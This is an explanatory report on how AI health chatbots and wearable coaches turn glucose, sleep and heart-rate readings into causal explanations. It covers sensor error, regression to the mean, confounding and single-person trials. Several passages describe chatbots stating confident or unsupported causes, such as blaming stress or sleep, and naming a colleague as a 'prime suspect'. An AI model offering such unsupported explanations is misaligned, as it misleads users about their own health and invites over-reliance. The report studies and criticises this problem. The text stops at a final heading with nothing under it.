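# Unverified explanations of personal health data by AI chatbots, and the risk of over-trust

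## What the chatbots do with personal health data

Health chatbots answer people's questions about their own bodies using data from their devices and medical records. The devices are mostly watches, rings and wristbands, along with continuous glucose monitors (CGMs), which are worn sensors that estimate blood glucose every few minutes from the fluid under the skin. A large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, turns the numbers into sentences. Someone who asks why they slept badly, or why their glucose rose after lunch, will usually get a reason such as stress, alcohol or a late meal. The reason is often plausible, but usually nobody has checked whether it is correct for that person.

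A *reading* is a number that a device reports, such as a glucose value, a sleep duration or a resting heart rate. A *causal explanation* is a statement about what caused a reading. An *unverified explanation* is a causal explanation that nobody has tested for the person whose reading it is, and it may be true or false.

### The products at the end of 2026

General chatbots can now read data from health apps. OpenAI tested a separate health area with a limited group early in the year and opened the feature to adults across the United States in July, as announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can connect medical records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data. Readings from WHOOP, Oura and Garmin devices come through Apple Health, though some of those companies' own scores may not transfer, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. A user can tap a chart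 to get a personalised explanation without typing a question, and ChatGPT can also send an update without being asked when it detects a new trend. In January, Anthropic introduced a similar link between Apple Health and its chatbot Claude, in beta for paying US subscribers. Claude can look for patterns across fitness readings and explain test results, according to MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on another connector, from the company HealthEx, through which Claude retrieves the parts of a medical record relevant to each question.

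The device makers have their own coaches. Google Health Coach, which runs on Google's Gemini models, came out of preview in May 2026 as part of a $9.99-a-month plan. Google (2026) promises that it will "connect the dots" across sleep, exercise, food, local weather and medical records. WHOOP, which sells a wristband, invites members to ask why their daily Recovery score dipped and to see how sleep consistency and exertion "contributed". Oura, which makes a ring, suggests that users ask its chatbot, Oura Advisor, the same kind of question about their Readiness Score.

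Glucose apps are the third kind. Dexcom (2024) announced that Gemini models would use glucose, activity and sleep data to help personalise the weekly summaries for Stelo, its over-the-counter glucose sensor. Stelo's app now gives up to three "insights" a day about the previous day, according to Wareable, and Dexcom (2026) scheduled a rebuilt version for July. Abbott's Libre Assist instead forecasts how a meal will affect glucose before the user eats it, as Fallabel (2026) explains in *Libre Assist Helps Make Eating Easier*.

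Levy, in the trade publication Drug Store News, passed on Dexcom's claim that its system reveals "a direct association between lifestyle choices and glucose levels", which means only that the two tend to occur together. By February 2026, Dexcom was promising in *Stelo Adds Enhanced Smart Meal Logging Features* (2026) that the app would reveal how behaviours "impact health", which is a claim about causes.

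### From showing to explaining

Earlier trackers showed users what had changed but left them to work out what it meant. The Quantified Self movement, which took shape around 2007 among people who logged their own sleep, work and exercise, hoped that enough measurement would bring self-knowledge, but often it didn't. Shaywitz (2026), in *The Narrative Machine*, recalls that Chris Anderson, a former editor of Wired, gave up after years of tracking and reported "no non-obvious lessons". Language models are beginning to interpret the data for users, according to Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*.

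Health chatbots also existed before language models, but they followed scripts and decision trees and worked mainly from what users typed about themselves (Lee and Calvo, 2026, *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*). For a long time, sensors gave users numbers without explaining them, and chatbots didn't have access to those numbers. WHOOP combined the two in 2023, and most of its competitors have followed.

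Julian Flieller, a runner whom Shaywitz discusses, shows the appeal. His tracker used to report a heart-rate variability (HRV) of 60, a measure of the variation in time between heartbeats that apps often present as a sign of recovery or stress. The number alone gave him "more stress than clarity". Now he gives it to Claude with his workout and sleep data, and gets an explanation of what it means for his training. Shaywitz thinks such an explanation might be exactly right, but he also points out how easily the software moves from collecting observations to interpreting them, and then to explaining what happened. That last step involves a claim about causes, which is hard to tell apart from the recorded data in a fluent paragraph.

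Lee and Calvo add a reason why the change might affect belief. They argue that people tend to regard words as subjective and sensor data as objective, so a sentence such as "you are stressed" seems more objective when it is based on sensor data, even though the sensor measured only a pulse. They call this an "illusion of objectivity". This is a design argument rather than an experimental result, but it applies specifically to these products because they can show a graph beside a guess about the cause of a bad night, which an ordinary chatbot can't.

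There is still a good case for these tools. By OpenAI's count, more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and the information they need is often scattered across hospital portals, apps and wearables. Google observes that many people do not know what to do with so much data. Clinicians have little time to go through it with them, whereas an AI coach is inexpensive and available at three in the morning, as Nautilus' otherwise wary *The Pitfalls of AI Health Coaches* concedes. In the same article, the exercise physiologist John Jakicic notes that behaviour often worsens before any clinical measure does, so software that detects this change could prompt a useful visit to the doctor. Much of the help these tools offer, such as explaining what HRV is or comparing a new lab result with the last three, is useful without any claim about causes.

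Users seem to like the result. In Oura's own survey of 3,655 people who tested Advisor, 60% agreed that it had helped them understand measures or ideas they had not grasped before, and 83% found its answers reliable. The first figure is decent evidence of a benefit, although the respondents had volunteered to test the product. The second measures trust at least as much as reliability, because testers could judge whether an answer matched their graphs and sounded sensible, but most could not judge whether the causes it gave were right.

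### One answer in four parts

Suppose a glucose-coaching chatbot gives this answer: "Your glucose reached 165 mg/dL after lunch because you slept badly; go to bed earlier." The answer contains a reading, a comparison, a causal claim and a piece of advice, and each needs a different check, even though together they sound like a single thought.

The reading is 165 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood. The user can first check it against the app's own graph, since a language model can miscopy a number; Oura warns that Advisor's data sometimes differ from what other parts of its app display. A finger-prick test at the time of the reading would check the sensor. The explanation "you slept badly" relies on a second measurement, a sleep estimate from a watch or ring, which may also be faulty. Scores that companies compute from several signals add another possible source of error. McNeal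 (2026) reports in *Google Health app 5.12 update revamps glucose, blood pressure, and resilience tracking* that Google's November 2026 update corrected Resilience Scores that had been too low. Before the update, a low score that a user asked about may have been the result of a software error.

"Reached" implies that 165 is high without saying what it is being compared with. The natural baseline is the same person's usual peak after lunch. If the last thirty lunches peaked at 150 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 15, then today's peak is (165 − 150) / 15 = 1 standard deviation above the average. If the peaks follow a bell curve, about one lunch in six goes at least that high, so there may be nothing to explain. Zhu and colleagues used one standard deviation below the average as their threshold for an anomalous day, so a day can count as anomalous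 and still be fairly ordinary. Checking the comparison takes a few weeks of stored readings and some arithmetic, which software does well.

"Because you slept badly" means that the same person's glucose would have peaked lower after the same lunch if they had slept well. This cannot be tested directly, because that day cannot be repeated after a good night. The closest test is a single-person trial, in which one person alternates between short and normal nights in random order, eats an identical lunch after each, and compares the glucose peaks. Even that would show only how short sleep usually affects this person's glucose. It would not prove what caused last Tuesday's peak, though it would give a guess about that peak much better support.

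A weaker check is to compare many ordinary days. WHOOP (2026) does this in a feature that links habits to Recovery. The feature shows an association only after a member has logged the habit at least five times as "yes" and five times as "no" within 90 days. Ten days is a small sample, and the days are not random, since someone may drink on the same nights they go to bed late. Still, WHOOP requires a minimum number of days and describes the result as an association. An explanation of one morning's dip need not meet any such minimum.

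The advice to go to bed earlier depends on more than whether short sleep caused the peak. An earlier bedtime has to produce more sleep, which it won't if a baby is waking the household at four. More sleep has to lower the peak by an amount that matters, and the peak has to be worth lowering, which is a medical judgment that can't be made from a sensor reading. An earlier bedtime might also help this person even if the explanation is wrong and a large bowl of rice at lunch caused the peak. A user can test the advice by following it for a while. Oura now offers plans of up to seven days for this, but cautions that seven days is often too short for body measurements to change.

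### Faults in the answer and faults in the reader

Researchers have several words for what can go wrong, and people often use them interchangeably. Three describe the answer.

A *hallucination* is something a model states as fact that is false or has no basis in its source. It would have been a hallucination if the coach had written "your glucose reached 165 after your noon run" when there was no run.

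Zhu and colleagues coined the term *epistemic overreach* (EO) for an explanation that implies more than the available data can justify, whether or not it is false. Suppose the coach has a record of one short night and one high peak, but nothing about the food. Explaining the peak with "Because you slept badly" would then be overreach, even though both readings are correct. Their audit of such explanations uses sixteen yes-or-no questions, and the score is the share answered "yes". The sample answer would get at least three, for a score of at least 3/16, or about 0.19, because it names a cause the data do not support, treats two things that occurred together as cause and effect, and does not hedge. This score is low even though the data do not support the answer's main claim, because the audit counts kinds of overreach without weighing how much each one matters.

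*Calibration* is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A chatbot that marks a hundred explanations as "90% likely" is *miscalibrated* if only sixty are correct. Detecting this requires checking whether many explanations are correct.

The other two terms describe the person. *Over-trust* is believing a system's statements more than their accuracy or support warrants, as when the user is sure that sleep caused the glucose peak. *Over-reliance* is acting on the statements when one should not. Nautilus describes a hypothetical tired user whose coach links the fatigue to long fasts. The user shortens the fasts, feels a bit better and drops the plan to see a doctor, who might have found an underactive thyroid. Over-trust can lead to over-reliance, but either can occur without the other. Many people would go to bed earlier just in case, even if they didn't believe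 the explanation of their glucose, while others would believe it and still stay up late.

The difference between a false explanation and an unsupported one matters most when the explanation happens to be true. If a careful trial later showed that short nights do raise this person's glucose after lunch, by about as much as the coach implied, the coach's explanation would probably have been right. It would still have been unsupported when given, because it was based on only one night and one lunch. The coach might well have given the same explanation to someone whose glucose does not respond to sleep at all, so being right once is no reason to believe its next explanation.

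Hedged explanations can also go beyond the data. "Poor sleep may have contributed to your peak" is less confident, which is an improvement, but it still singles out sleep over a bigger portion, different food or no walk afterwards, and the data give no reason to do so. If poor sleep raises glucose in many people, the hedged sentence seems a fair statement of a possibility, but its support comes from knowledge about people in general and would be equally available after any short night. Zhu and colleagues are stricter. They count only the evidence in the case at hand, and hold that a plausible and carefully worded explanation can still go beyond it. An answer that passed their test might read: "You slept less than usual and your glucose peaked higher than usual. These records can't show whether the two are connected, and they contain nothing about what you ate." Lee and Calvo would have the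 software ask a question at this point. In their example of a raised heart rate, it could ask about exercise, caffeine or a stressful meeting before settling on "stress".

### Why users can rarely check a cause

Users can check a reading with a second instrument, but no instrument records why an unusual day happened, and Zhu and colleagues note that users have few outside ways to verify the explanation. They can compare it with what they remember, but the chatbot has already used some of that information. Oura Advisor, for example, asks up to three questions about things the ring cannot detect, such as caffeine habits or work schedules, before it proposes a plan. These questions are a sensible way to fill a gap, but if the later advice matches what the user knows about their coffee drinking, that does not independently confirm it.

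Shaywitz describes an engineer in India who combined his calendar with his heart-rate data and asked Claude which colleague was causing him stress. Claude's answer named a "prime suspect". The answer may have been correct, but the engineer could check it only against his own impression of the colleague. If that impression was already strong, he had little need for the analysis.

Following the advice and waiting for an improvement is also a poor test of an explanation. An unusually high glucose peak tends to be followed by a lower one whatever the user does, because most peaks are lower, and a user who went to bed earlier on the chatbot's advice will credit the earlier bedtime. A forecast is easier to check than an explanation of a past reading because it predicts a result at a known time. When Libre Assist predicts how a meal will affect glucose, the user can eat the meal and compare the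 prediction with the sensor's readings the same afternoon.

OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encourages users to verify important information. The small print in Google's November update, which McNeal reproduces, reads "Check responses for accuracy". Users can check a bedtime or a step count in a few seconds by opening the app's own charts, but the charts can't show whether the bedtime caused the glucose level.

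## What a reading can and cannot show about its cause

Nobody can explain why a reading was unusual unless its error is smaller than the difference that needs explaining. Consumer devices are accurate enough for some measures but not for others.

### Glucose sensors

A CGM's filament sits under the skin, where an enzyme reacts with glucose in the fluid between the cells and produces a small current, which software converts into a glucose value. Glucose takes time to pass from the blood into that fluid, so the sensor generally runs 5 to 15 minutes behind. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* (Colobatiu, Mihaiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the delay matters most after meals and during exercise, when glucose changes quickly. Users also tend to ask about those times. Taking more than 1,000 mg of vitamin C a day can also distort readings from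 Abbott's current Libre sensors, and a chatbot that has no record of the tablets will look for another cause, such as the user's lunch or sleep.

Researchers usually report a glucose sensor's accuracy as the average gap between its values and a reference blood test, as a percentage of the blood test value. If the blood test gives 150 mg/dL and the sensor gives 135, the gap is 10%. Colobatiu and colleagues cite an average of about 10% as good enough for people to monitor glucose without routine finger-pricks. *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation* lists about 8% for Dexcom's G7 and Abbott's Libre 3, both under controlled conditions, and 17.2% for a Sinocare sensor that people wore at home. Part of that difference may come from errors in the finger-prick meter that the home study used as its reference.

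Accuracy also gets worse after eating. *Clinical performance evaluation of the SiJoy GS1 continuous glucose monitor* reports that the sensor's average error rose from 8% before healthy adults drank glucose to almost 17% half an hour later. When the researchers matched each blood sample with the sensor value from 15 minutes afterwards, the half-hour error fell to 9.5%, so much of the error came from the sensor's delay.

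A user also cannot assume that the error always runs in one direction. *Analytical Performance of the FreeStyle Libre 2 Glucose Sensor* (Fellinger, Brandt and colleagues, 2024) reported that, in 44 healthy men given a glucose drink, the sensor read 11 mg/dL too low on average, with individual readings mostly between 43 mg/dL too low and 21 mg/dL too high. *Continuous glucose monitor overestimates glycemia* (Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) reported that sensors worn by 15 healthy adults read about 16 mg/dL higher than finger-prick tests. In that study, the size of the error depended on the person and the food. The sensors overstated the time people spent above 140 mg/dL about fourfold, and they made a commercial fruit smoothie look worse than the blood tests did. The smoothie maker innocent drinks funded the study, according to the University of Bath's *Continuous Glucose Monitors (CGMs) may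 give misleading results for non-diabetic adults*. The funding is a reason to want the smoothie result repeated, but the general warning about sensor error does not depend on that result.

### Sleep, fitness and heart rate

A sleep laboratory records brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. A watch measures movement with a motion sensor and pulse with a light, and its software infers sleep stages from the two. Someone lying awake and still produces much the same readings as someone asleep. In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025) had 62 adults spend a night in the laboratory wearing two to four trackers each. Every tracker detected more than 90% of the time asleep, but none detected much more than half of the time awake.

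The table shows how closely five of the trackers matched the laboratory. Kappa measures agreement on sleep stages, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the range that should contain about 95% of the errors.

| Tracker | Kappa | Average error in deep sleep (minutes) | Range of errors (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 0.53 | −25 | −86 to +36 |
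| Fitbit Sense | 0.42 | −4 | −72 to +64 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 0.41 | −2 | −66 to +62 |
| WHOOP 4.0 | 0.37 | +31 | −30 to +93 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 0.21 | +44 | −199 to +288 |

The sleepers averaged a little over an hour of deep sleep, so errors of this size can make a normal night look like a bad one. Some of the spread may be a steady error for each wearer, which would cancel out when the app compares a night with that wearer's own average. The study can't separate this from error that changes from night to night, because each person spent only one night in the laboratory. Still, when a chatbot explains a 20-minute drop in deep sleep, the drop may well be a measurement error.

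A watch's fitness estimate is also an inference. VO2 max is the most oxygen a body can use per minute during all-out exercise, and a laboratory measures it by analysing the breath of someone running or cycling to exhaustion. A watch usually estimates it from the pulse at a given pace and details such as age and weight, because a fit person's heart beats more slowly at the same speed. Hot weather, a soft trail or a drug that slows the heart also changes the pulse at that speed, so the estimate can change even if fitness stays the same. At least one chatbot has nevertheless graded a user's heart health partly on such an estimate.

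Heart-rate readings during sleep are much more accurate. Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, compared five wearables with a chest strap that records the heart's electrical signal, over 536 nights from 13 adults. Average errors were 3% or less for resting heart rate, and ranged from 6% for the newest Oura ring to 16% for a Polar watch for heart rate variability. Dial and colleagues also measured each night against the wearer's own baseline, and the average error in resting heart rate was less than a third of that person's usual night-to-night variation. A clear rise in the reading therefore usually reflects a real rise in resting heart rate.

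Brands also measure HRV over different parts of the night. Oura averages the whole night, Polar uses the first four hours, and WHOOP gives most weight to the last period of deep sleep. After a late drink, a Polar watch could show a poor night while a WHOOP band showed a normal one, and only the Polar reading would give a chatbot something to explain. Two WHOOP employees, Grosicki and Presby (2025), replied to Dial and colleagues in *Accurate comparison of wearables requires contextual equivalence* that a fair comparison needs matching measurement conditions. They have a commercial interest, but their objection is reasonable, since the study had to compare WHOOP's weighted figure with a whole-night average.

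### Two lunches, 25 points apart

Suppose a user's glucose peaks at 140 mg/dL after lunch on Monday and at 165 after the same lunch on Tuesday, and a chatbot attributes the higher peak to poor sleep on Monday night. Suppose also that the sensor's average error is 9%, that its errors follow a bell curve, and that the errors at the two lunches are independent.

On a bell curve, the average absolute error is about 0.8 of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation is 9% / 0.8, or about 11.3%. That is 15.8 mg/dL at the lower peak and 18.6 at the higher one. The standard deviation of the difference between the peaks is √(15.8² + 18.6²), or about 24 mg/dL, only slightly less than the gap of 25. If the true peaks had been identical, sensor error alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten.

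The assumption that the errors are independent is weak. In *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety*, a trial of the Yuwell CT3 sensor in 71 people with diabetes, the overall error was 9.1%, but almost two-thirds of the sensors averaged less than 10% while one in eleven averaged more than 20%. Errors evidently cluster within a sensor. If one sensor recorded both lunches and it reads high, both peaks are too high, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 24 to about 17, and error alone would produce such a gap about 15% of the time. A user who changes sensors between the lunches loses this advantage. Even with one sensor the cancellation is incomplete, because the error from the delay depends on how fast glucose was rising each time.

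The gap may also be real but have nothing to do with sleep. Hengist, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Imprecision nutrition?*, studied 30 adults without diabetes who lived on a research ward and received each meal twice, usually a week apart. They compared 1,056 pairs of glucose responses, measured as the average rise over the two hours after each meal. The correlation between first and second servings was only 0.43 with one brand of sensor and 0.47 with the other. For 95% of the pairs, the two responses differed by up to about 31 mg/dL, while a drink of pure glucose raised the average by only about 40 mg/dL. One person's responses to the same meal varied about as much as their responses to different meals.

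Hengist and colleagues then tried to explain the differences between servings using records of how much carbohydrate people ate, how long they took to eat it, what they snacked on, whether they exercised and what their glucose was beforehand. Together, these factors explained at most 25% of the variation. A chatbot usually has less information than a research ward that weighs food to a tenth of a gram.

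The study's weaknesses are that it used older sensors, let participants eat as much as they liked, and did not record when they ate snacks. However, restricting the comparison to servings within 100 kilocalories of each other barely changed the results. Sensor error probably accounts for some of the variation, but other evidence suggests it does not account for all of it. Mass General, the Boston hospital, reports on a trial in which 394 healthy adults each wore two sensors at once. Sensors of the same brand agreed strongly on the response to a meal and on which meals raised glucose most. Those sensors were measuring the same meal, whereas the lunches in the example are two meals. If the sensors agree that well, more of the week-to-week variation must come from the body. Earlier studies of plain foods such as bread and muffins found more repeatable responses, so a simple food eaten alone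 may be a better test than a full dinner.

### Ordinary bad days

An app has to decide which days to explain. If it uses Zhu and colleagues' threshold of one standard deviation below the person's baseline, and the measure follows a bell curve, it will flag about 16% of days, or 58 a year, by chance alone.

Most apps track several measures. If an app tracks three and they vary independently, the chance that none is flagged on a given day is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.60. The other 40% of days have at least one flag, so the chatbot has something to explain almost three days a week. Real measures are correlated, since a poor night can both lower HRV and raise resting heart rate, so the true figure would be between 16% and 40%. A stricter rule of two standard deviations would flag about eight days a year for one measure, but it would miss some early signs of illness.

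These days have causes even if we call them chance. A slightly low HRV may reflect a warm bedroom, a salty dinner, the end of a hard training week and many other small influences that happened to lower it at the same time. A chatbot that says "Your HRV fell because of stress" assumes that one influence made the difference, but no single one needs to have done so.

### The day after a bad day

Better readings tend to follow bad ones. Suppose someone's HRV averages 60 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10, and each day's value has a correlation of 0.3 with the next day's. One morning it is 40, or 2 standard deviations below average. The expected value for the next morning is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 standard deviations from average, or 54 milliseconds. If the values follow a bell curve, about 93% of such mornings will be followed by a better one.

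An unusually bad day is usually followed by a better one, an effect called *regression to the mean*. If a chatbot comments only on bad days, an improvement will follow almost all of its advice, including useless advice. The fair comparison is with equally bad days on which the user received no advice, but users rarely have a record of those.

The effect is clear in the data from Hengist and colleagues. The third of meals that raised glucose most in the first week produced responses 99% above average on one brand of sensor and 132% above average on the other. When participants ate the same meals a week later, the responses were 59% and 60% above average. Roughly half of the excess had disappeared without any advice. The rest remained, so some of those meals probably did raise glucose more than others. But an app that warned the user after the first serving would have overstated the problem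 and then attributed the improvement to its warning.

### Too many possible causes

Even a real and lasting change can have a misleading explanation. A birthday dinner may involve wine, a heavy late meal and a short night, followed by low HRV the next morning. Over a year of data, the wine, the meal and the short night will each be associated with low HRV, partly because they tend to occur together. This is called *confounding*. Another factor affects both the supposed cause and the reading, or occurs alongside the supposed cause and produces the effect attributed to it. Statistical methods can adjust for a confounder that the app has recorded. But the ring records sleep every night, while the app has data on wine only if the wearer logs it, so the app's explanations will tend to favour what the ring measures.

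The supposed effect can also be the cause. Someone who skips the gym whenever they feel run-down will have a record that links rest days with low HRV, although the rest did not cause it. The app can create the same problem. A user who sees a poor recovery score at breakfast may feel worse and log a stressful day, and that evening's data will link stress with poor recovery.

Some associations arise partly from how a value is calculated. Hengist and colleagues found that when glucose was higher before one of two identical meals, the rise after that meal tended to be smaller. Physiology may explain some of this, but if sensor error makes the starting value too high, the rise measured from it will look too small. A chatbot could easily turn this association into advice to have a snack before lunch.

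Searching for associations across many habits and readings makes false discoveries more likely. An app that compares 20 habits with 5 readings makes 100 comparisons. If it accepts any association that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, it will produce about five false discoveries on average, even when no habit has any effect. A researcher who knows how many comparisons were made can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence as that number grows.

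A chatbot explaining one bad night faces a similar problem, even if it calculates no correlations. Suppose it has ten facts about the previous day, such as bedtime, steps and meal times, and each is unusual on 16% of days. If they vary independently, at least one will be unusual on about 82% of days. The chatbot can therefore usually find something to blame, whether or not it had any effect. Asking the user first, as Lee and Calvo propose, can rule out a few explanations. If the user had just run for a bus, the chatbot can avoid wrongly attributing a reading to stress, but if they had a meeting and two coffees, the cause is still unclear.

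### Testing a cause on one person

A single-person trial deals with most of these problems. A careful test of the claim that short nights raise a person's glucose after lunch would go something like this:

1. Turn the claim into a comparison with a number in it. Here, a night of five and a half hours in bed instead of eight raises the average glucose over the two hours after lunch by at least 10 mg/dL.
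2. Choose one lunch and weigh it each time. Eat it at the same hour and do the same thing afterwards.
3. Arrange the test days in pairs, each with one short and one normal night, and toss a coin to decide which comes first. Leave at least one ordinary night between them so that the effect of the first can wear off.
4. Use one sensor for both days of a pair, and avoid its first day. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems*, a study of diabetes emergencies, the average error was 13.6% on the first day and 10.4% afterwards.
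5. Decide beforehand how many pairs to complete, and don't stop early because the results look good.
6. Subtract the normal-night result from the short-night result in each pair, average the differences, and compare that average with how much the differences vary.

Unlike an ordinary diary, this method uses a coin toss to decide which nights are short, so short nights no longer tend to coincide with parties, deadlines or colds. Repetition averages out sensor error and the body's own variation. *Are there interindividual differences in the reactive hypoglycaemia response to breakfast?* used this type of design with 12 healthy men, who each ate breakfast on two occasions and fasted on two others, in random order. Repeating both conditions lets researchers check whether a man who responds strongly once does so again.

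The main difficulty is the number of pairs needed. The results from Hengist and colleagues imply that the difference between two servings of the same meal has a standard deviation of about 16 mg/dL, so a trial needs about 22 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 10 mg/dL at the usual 5% threshold. That means eating 44 identical lunches and deliberately sleeping badly on 22 nights, over about three months. An effect of 20 mg/dL would need only about seven pairs. Carefully weighed lunches might vary less than the ward's meals did, which would shorten the trial, but few people will do even a short trial to check a remark from an app.

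Testing more lunches will not remove some limits. The user knows which nights were short and may move less or snack more the next day, so the trial measures the combined effect of lost sleep and those changes in behavior. Nobody can randomly assign a divorce or an infection, and an effect that takes months to build up will not appear in a two-day comparison. And if short nights turned out to add 10 mg/dL on average for this person, the best estimate for the lunch that came out 25 mg/dL higher would be that sleep contributed about 10, with the rest still unexplained.

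### What general knowledge adds

A defender of the chatbots could argue that people usually accept ordinary explanations without a trial. If a user drank alcohol, which lowers HRV, and had low HRV the next morning, a sensible friend would conclude that the alcohol caused it, and so would many doctors.

This is a decent argument for alcohol, although there is less evidence on day-to-day changes within one person than one might expect. Hernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Resting Heart Rate Variability Measured by Consumer Wearables*, reanalysed five studies that had followed people over time. In one of them, 25 student interns in the Netherlands measured their HRV on an average of 60 mornings each, and it was higher after days on which they drank less. Across the studies, however, a person's HRV had no significant relationship with their general stress or mood the day before. The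 studies could have missed a small effect, because people's ratings of their own stress are crude, but the evidence for attributing low HRV to the previous day's stress is much weaker than the evidence for attributing it to drinking.

General knowledge gives a *prior probability*, which is how likely an explanation is before anyone looks at the particular case. How well this supports an explanation depends on numbers the chatbot seldom has. Suppose a man's HRV is low on 16% of mornings after no alcohol and on 40% of mornings after two glasses of wine. If the wine is the only relevant difference and never prevents a low reading, then of the 40 low mornings in every 100 after wine, 16 would have been low anyway and 24 would not have been low without the wine. Those 24 are 60% of the low mornings, so "probably the wine" is a fair answer.

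A woman might instead have low HRV on 16% of mornings without wine and 20% of mornings after it. The wine would then make the difference on only 4 of every 20 low mornings after drinking, so blaming it would be wrong four times out of five. Alcohol lowers HRV in both people, and both had a low reading after drinking. A chatbot that knows only that general fact and last night's reading cannot tell them apart. It would need a long record of mornings with and without wine the night before, preferably from weeks in which a coin toss decided whether the person drank each evening.

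## How a language model turns readings into a causal explanation

Suppose a woman asks a health chatbot, "Why was my HRV low last night?" Her ring recorded a heart rate variability of 46 milliseconds. Her average is 60, with a standard deviation of 10, so the reading is 1.4 standard deviations below her normal. Software first has to find that number and pass it to a language model, which then generates an answer. An error in finding the number can lead the model to explain the wrong night. Even if every number is right, the model can add a cause that her data don't support.

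### How the readings reach the model

The amount of text a language model can take in at once, its *context window*, is limited. Long-term raw data from a wearable won't fit, according to *HiMe* (2026), which describes a health agent that people can run on their own hardware. The software therefore gives the model a selection. In the coaching app described in *Bloom* (2025), the model requests a measure, a date and a level of detail, and the phone returns the figures as text, sometimes with a chart for the user. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research prototype in which the model sees descriptions of the data tables and some summary statistics, writes code to analyse the data, and receives the output.

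Averaging can hide the night in question. The default in *Bloom* is one figure per month. If the woman had 29 nights at 60 and one at 46, the average would be 59.5, and the low night would not show. The app's developers also found that language models could not reliably do date arithmetic, so they let the model write "last week" and had ordinary software convert it to dates. Even "last night" is ambiguous, because an app may file sleep that began on Thursday and ended on Friday under either date.

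An early error of this kind is hard to correct later. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that works out the dates, fetches their records, converts them to text and answers from that text. Separate components then write the analysis and advice, using only the results they receive from earlier steps. If the first step wrongly picks Wednesday night, the woman will get a fluent explanation of the wrong night. Such errors were rare in Yang's tests, where the system answered 98.3% of 1,500 retrieval questions correctly, but the users were synthetic and each had only one month of tidy records.

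*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the wearable data and blood tests of 200 real people, with up to 500 days of data each. The models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%, where guessing would score 10%, and they generally struggled to compute answers from the raw measurements. *ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which GPT-5.2, a capable model with access to tools, calculated an average resting heart rate over the wrong time window.

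Missing days are a less obvious problem. If the ring's battery was flat on Tuesday, software that fetches "the last three nights" may skip Tuesday and return an older night without marking the gap. Researchers have tested this less than they could have, partly because they often clean the data first. *LifeAgentBench* (2026), for example, uses records whose missing and anomalous values its developers had already dealt with, and acknowledges that its results therefore don't show how models perform on unreliable data.

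The system can also miss a relevant fact that the user has already given it. The woman may have mentioned three weeks ago that she was starting night shifts. Many chatbots search their stored notes for passages similar in meaning to the current question, and a note about night shifts doesn't resemble a question about HRV. Li and colleagues warn that this kind of search tends to miss causally relevant passages from much earlier. In their tests, systems that relied on such memories scored 30–38%, compared with 48–58% for systems that queried a database, and the difference was largest on questions that asked for comparisons or explanations.

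### Why the answer names a cause

Even when the model receives the right night's readings, the right baseline and everything else the ring recorded, it generates its answer one small piece of text at a time, based on how likely each piece is to follow the question, the numbers and the words already written. It learned those likelihoods from a vast body of text that includes many articles about HRV.

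*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically what a model learns well from its training text. It learns spelling and grammar because the same patterns recur constantly. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if the date appears in the text, preferably more than once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

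The proof compares generating statements with a simpler task, sorting valid statements from errors. Kalai and colleagues show that a model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which it would missort an equal mix of the two using its own probabilities. An unknown birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing in the training text separates them. Sorting is then little better than a coin toss, and nearly every date the model generates will be wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the patterns in its training text. It does not make hallucination inevitable, because later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know".

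Health writers constantly repeat that alcohol lowers HRV, so a language model can learn this general claim well. It can still have no information about what caused one woman's low reading last Thursday, because nobody published the cause. The two claims use almost the same words, however, and the question "Why was my HRV low?" invites the particular one because it assumes that there is a reason to give. Most people who write about low HRV go on to suggest stress, alcohol, a late meal or hard training, so the model is likely to name one of these as the cause. It is less likely to answer "No particular reason", although ordinary variation alone would make about one night in twelve this low if her readings follow a bell curve.

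A sample conversation from the Google prototype shows how easily a general claim can become an explanation of one person's data. A user asks about their biggest sleep problem. The reply lists deep sleep at about 12.7% of the night, below a recommended 20–25%, and an average daily readiness score of 48.9, below an ideal of at least 70. It then adds, "These two things are likely related." The support given is a general claim that low deep sleep can often affect readiness, but two low averages can't show that one lowered the other in this person. The reply also includes questions about bedtimes, routines and whether the user feels rested, which are a better way to find out.

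Experiments support parts of this account. Zhu and colleagues found that models often described an unusual day correctly and then added a cause, such as stress or fatigue, that the data did not support. Telling the models to keep to the evidence made this less common but did not eliminate it, so the wording of the request matters. But the instructions also covered other things, such as how to treat missing data and uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of asking "why".

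When Lee and colleagues removed a user's history from questions that depended on it, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 39.8%, so the answers had drawn on the personal data. Yet 39.8% is four times the accuracy of guessing, so a model can often pick a plausible answer about someone whose history it has not seen. General health knowledge is the obvious source, although clues in the questions could also have helped. It is a fairly safe inference that the word "stress" in an answer comes from health articles in the training text, but no experiment here traces that link.

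### Different causes on different runs

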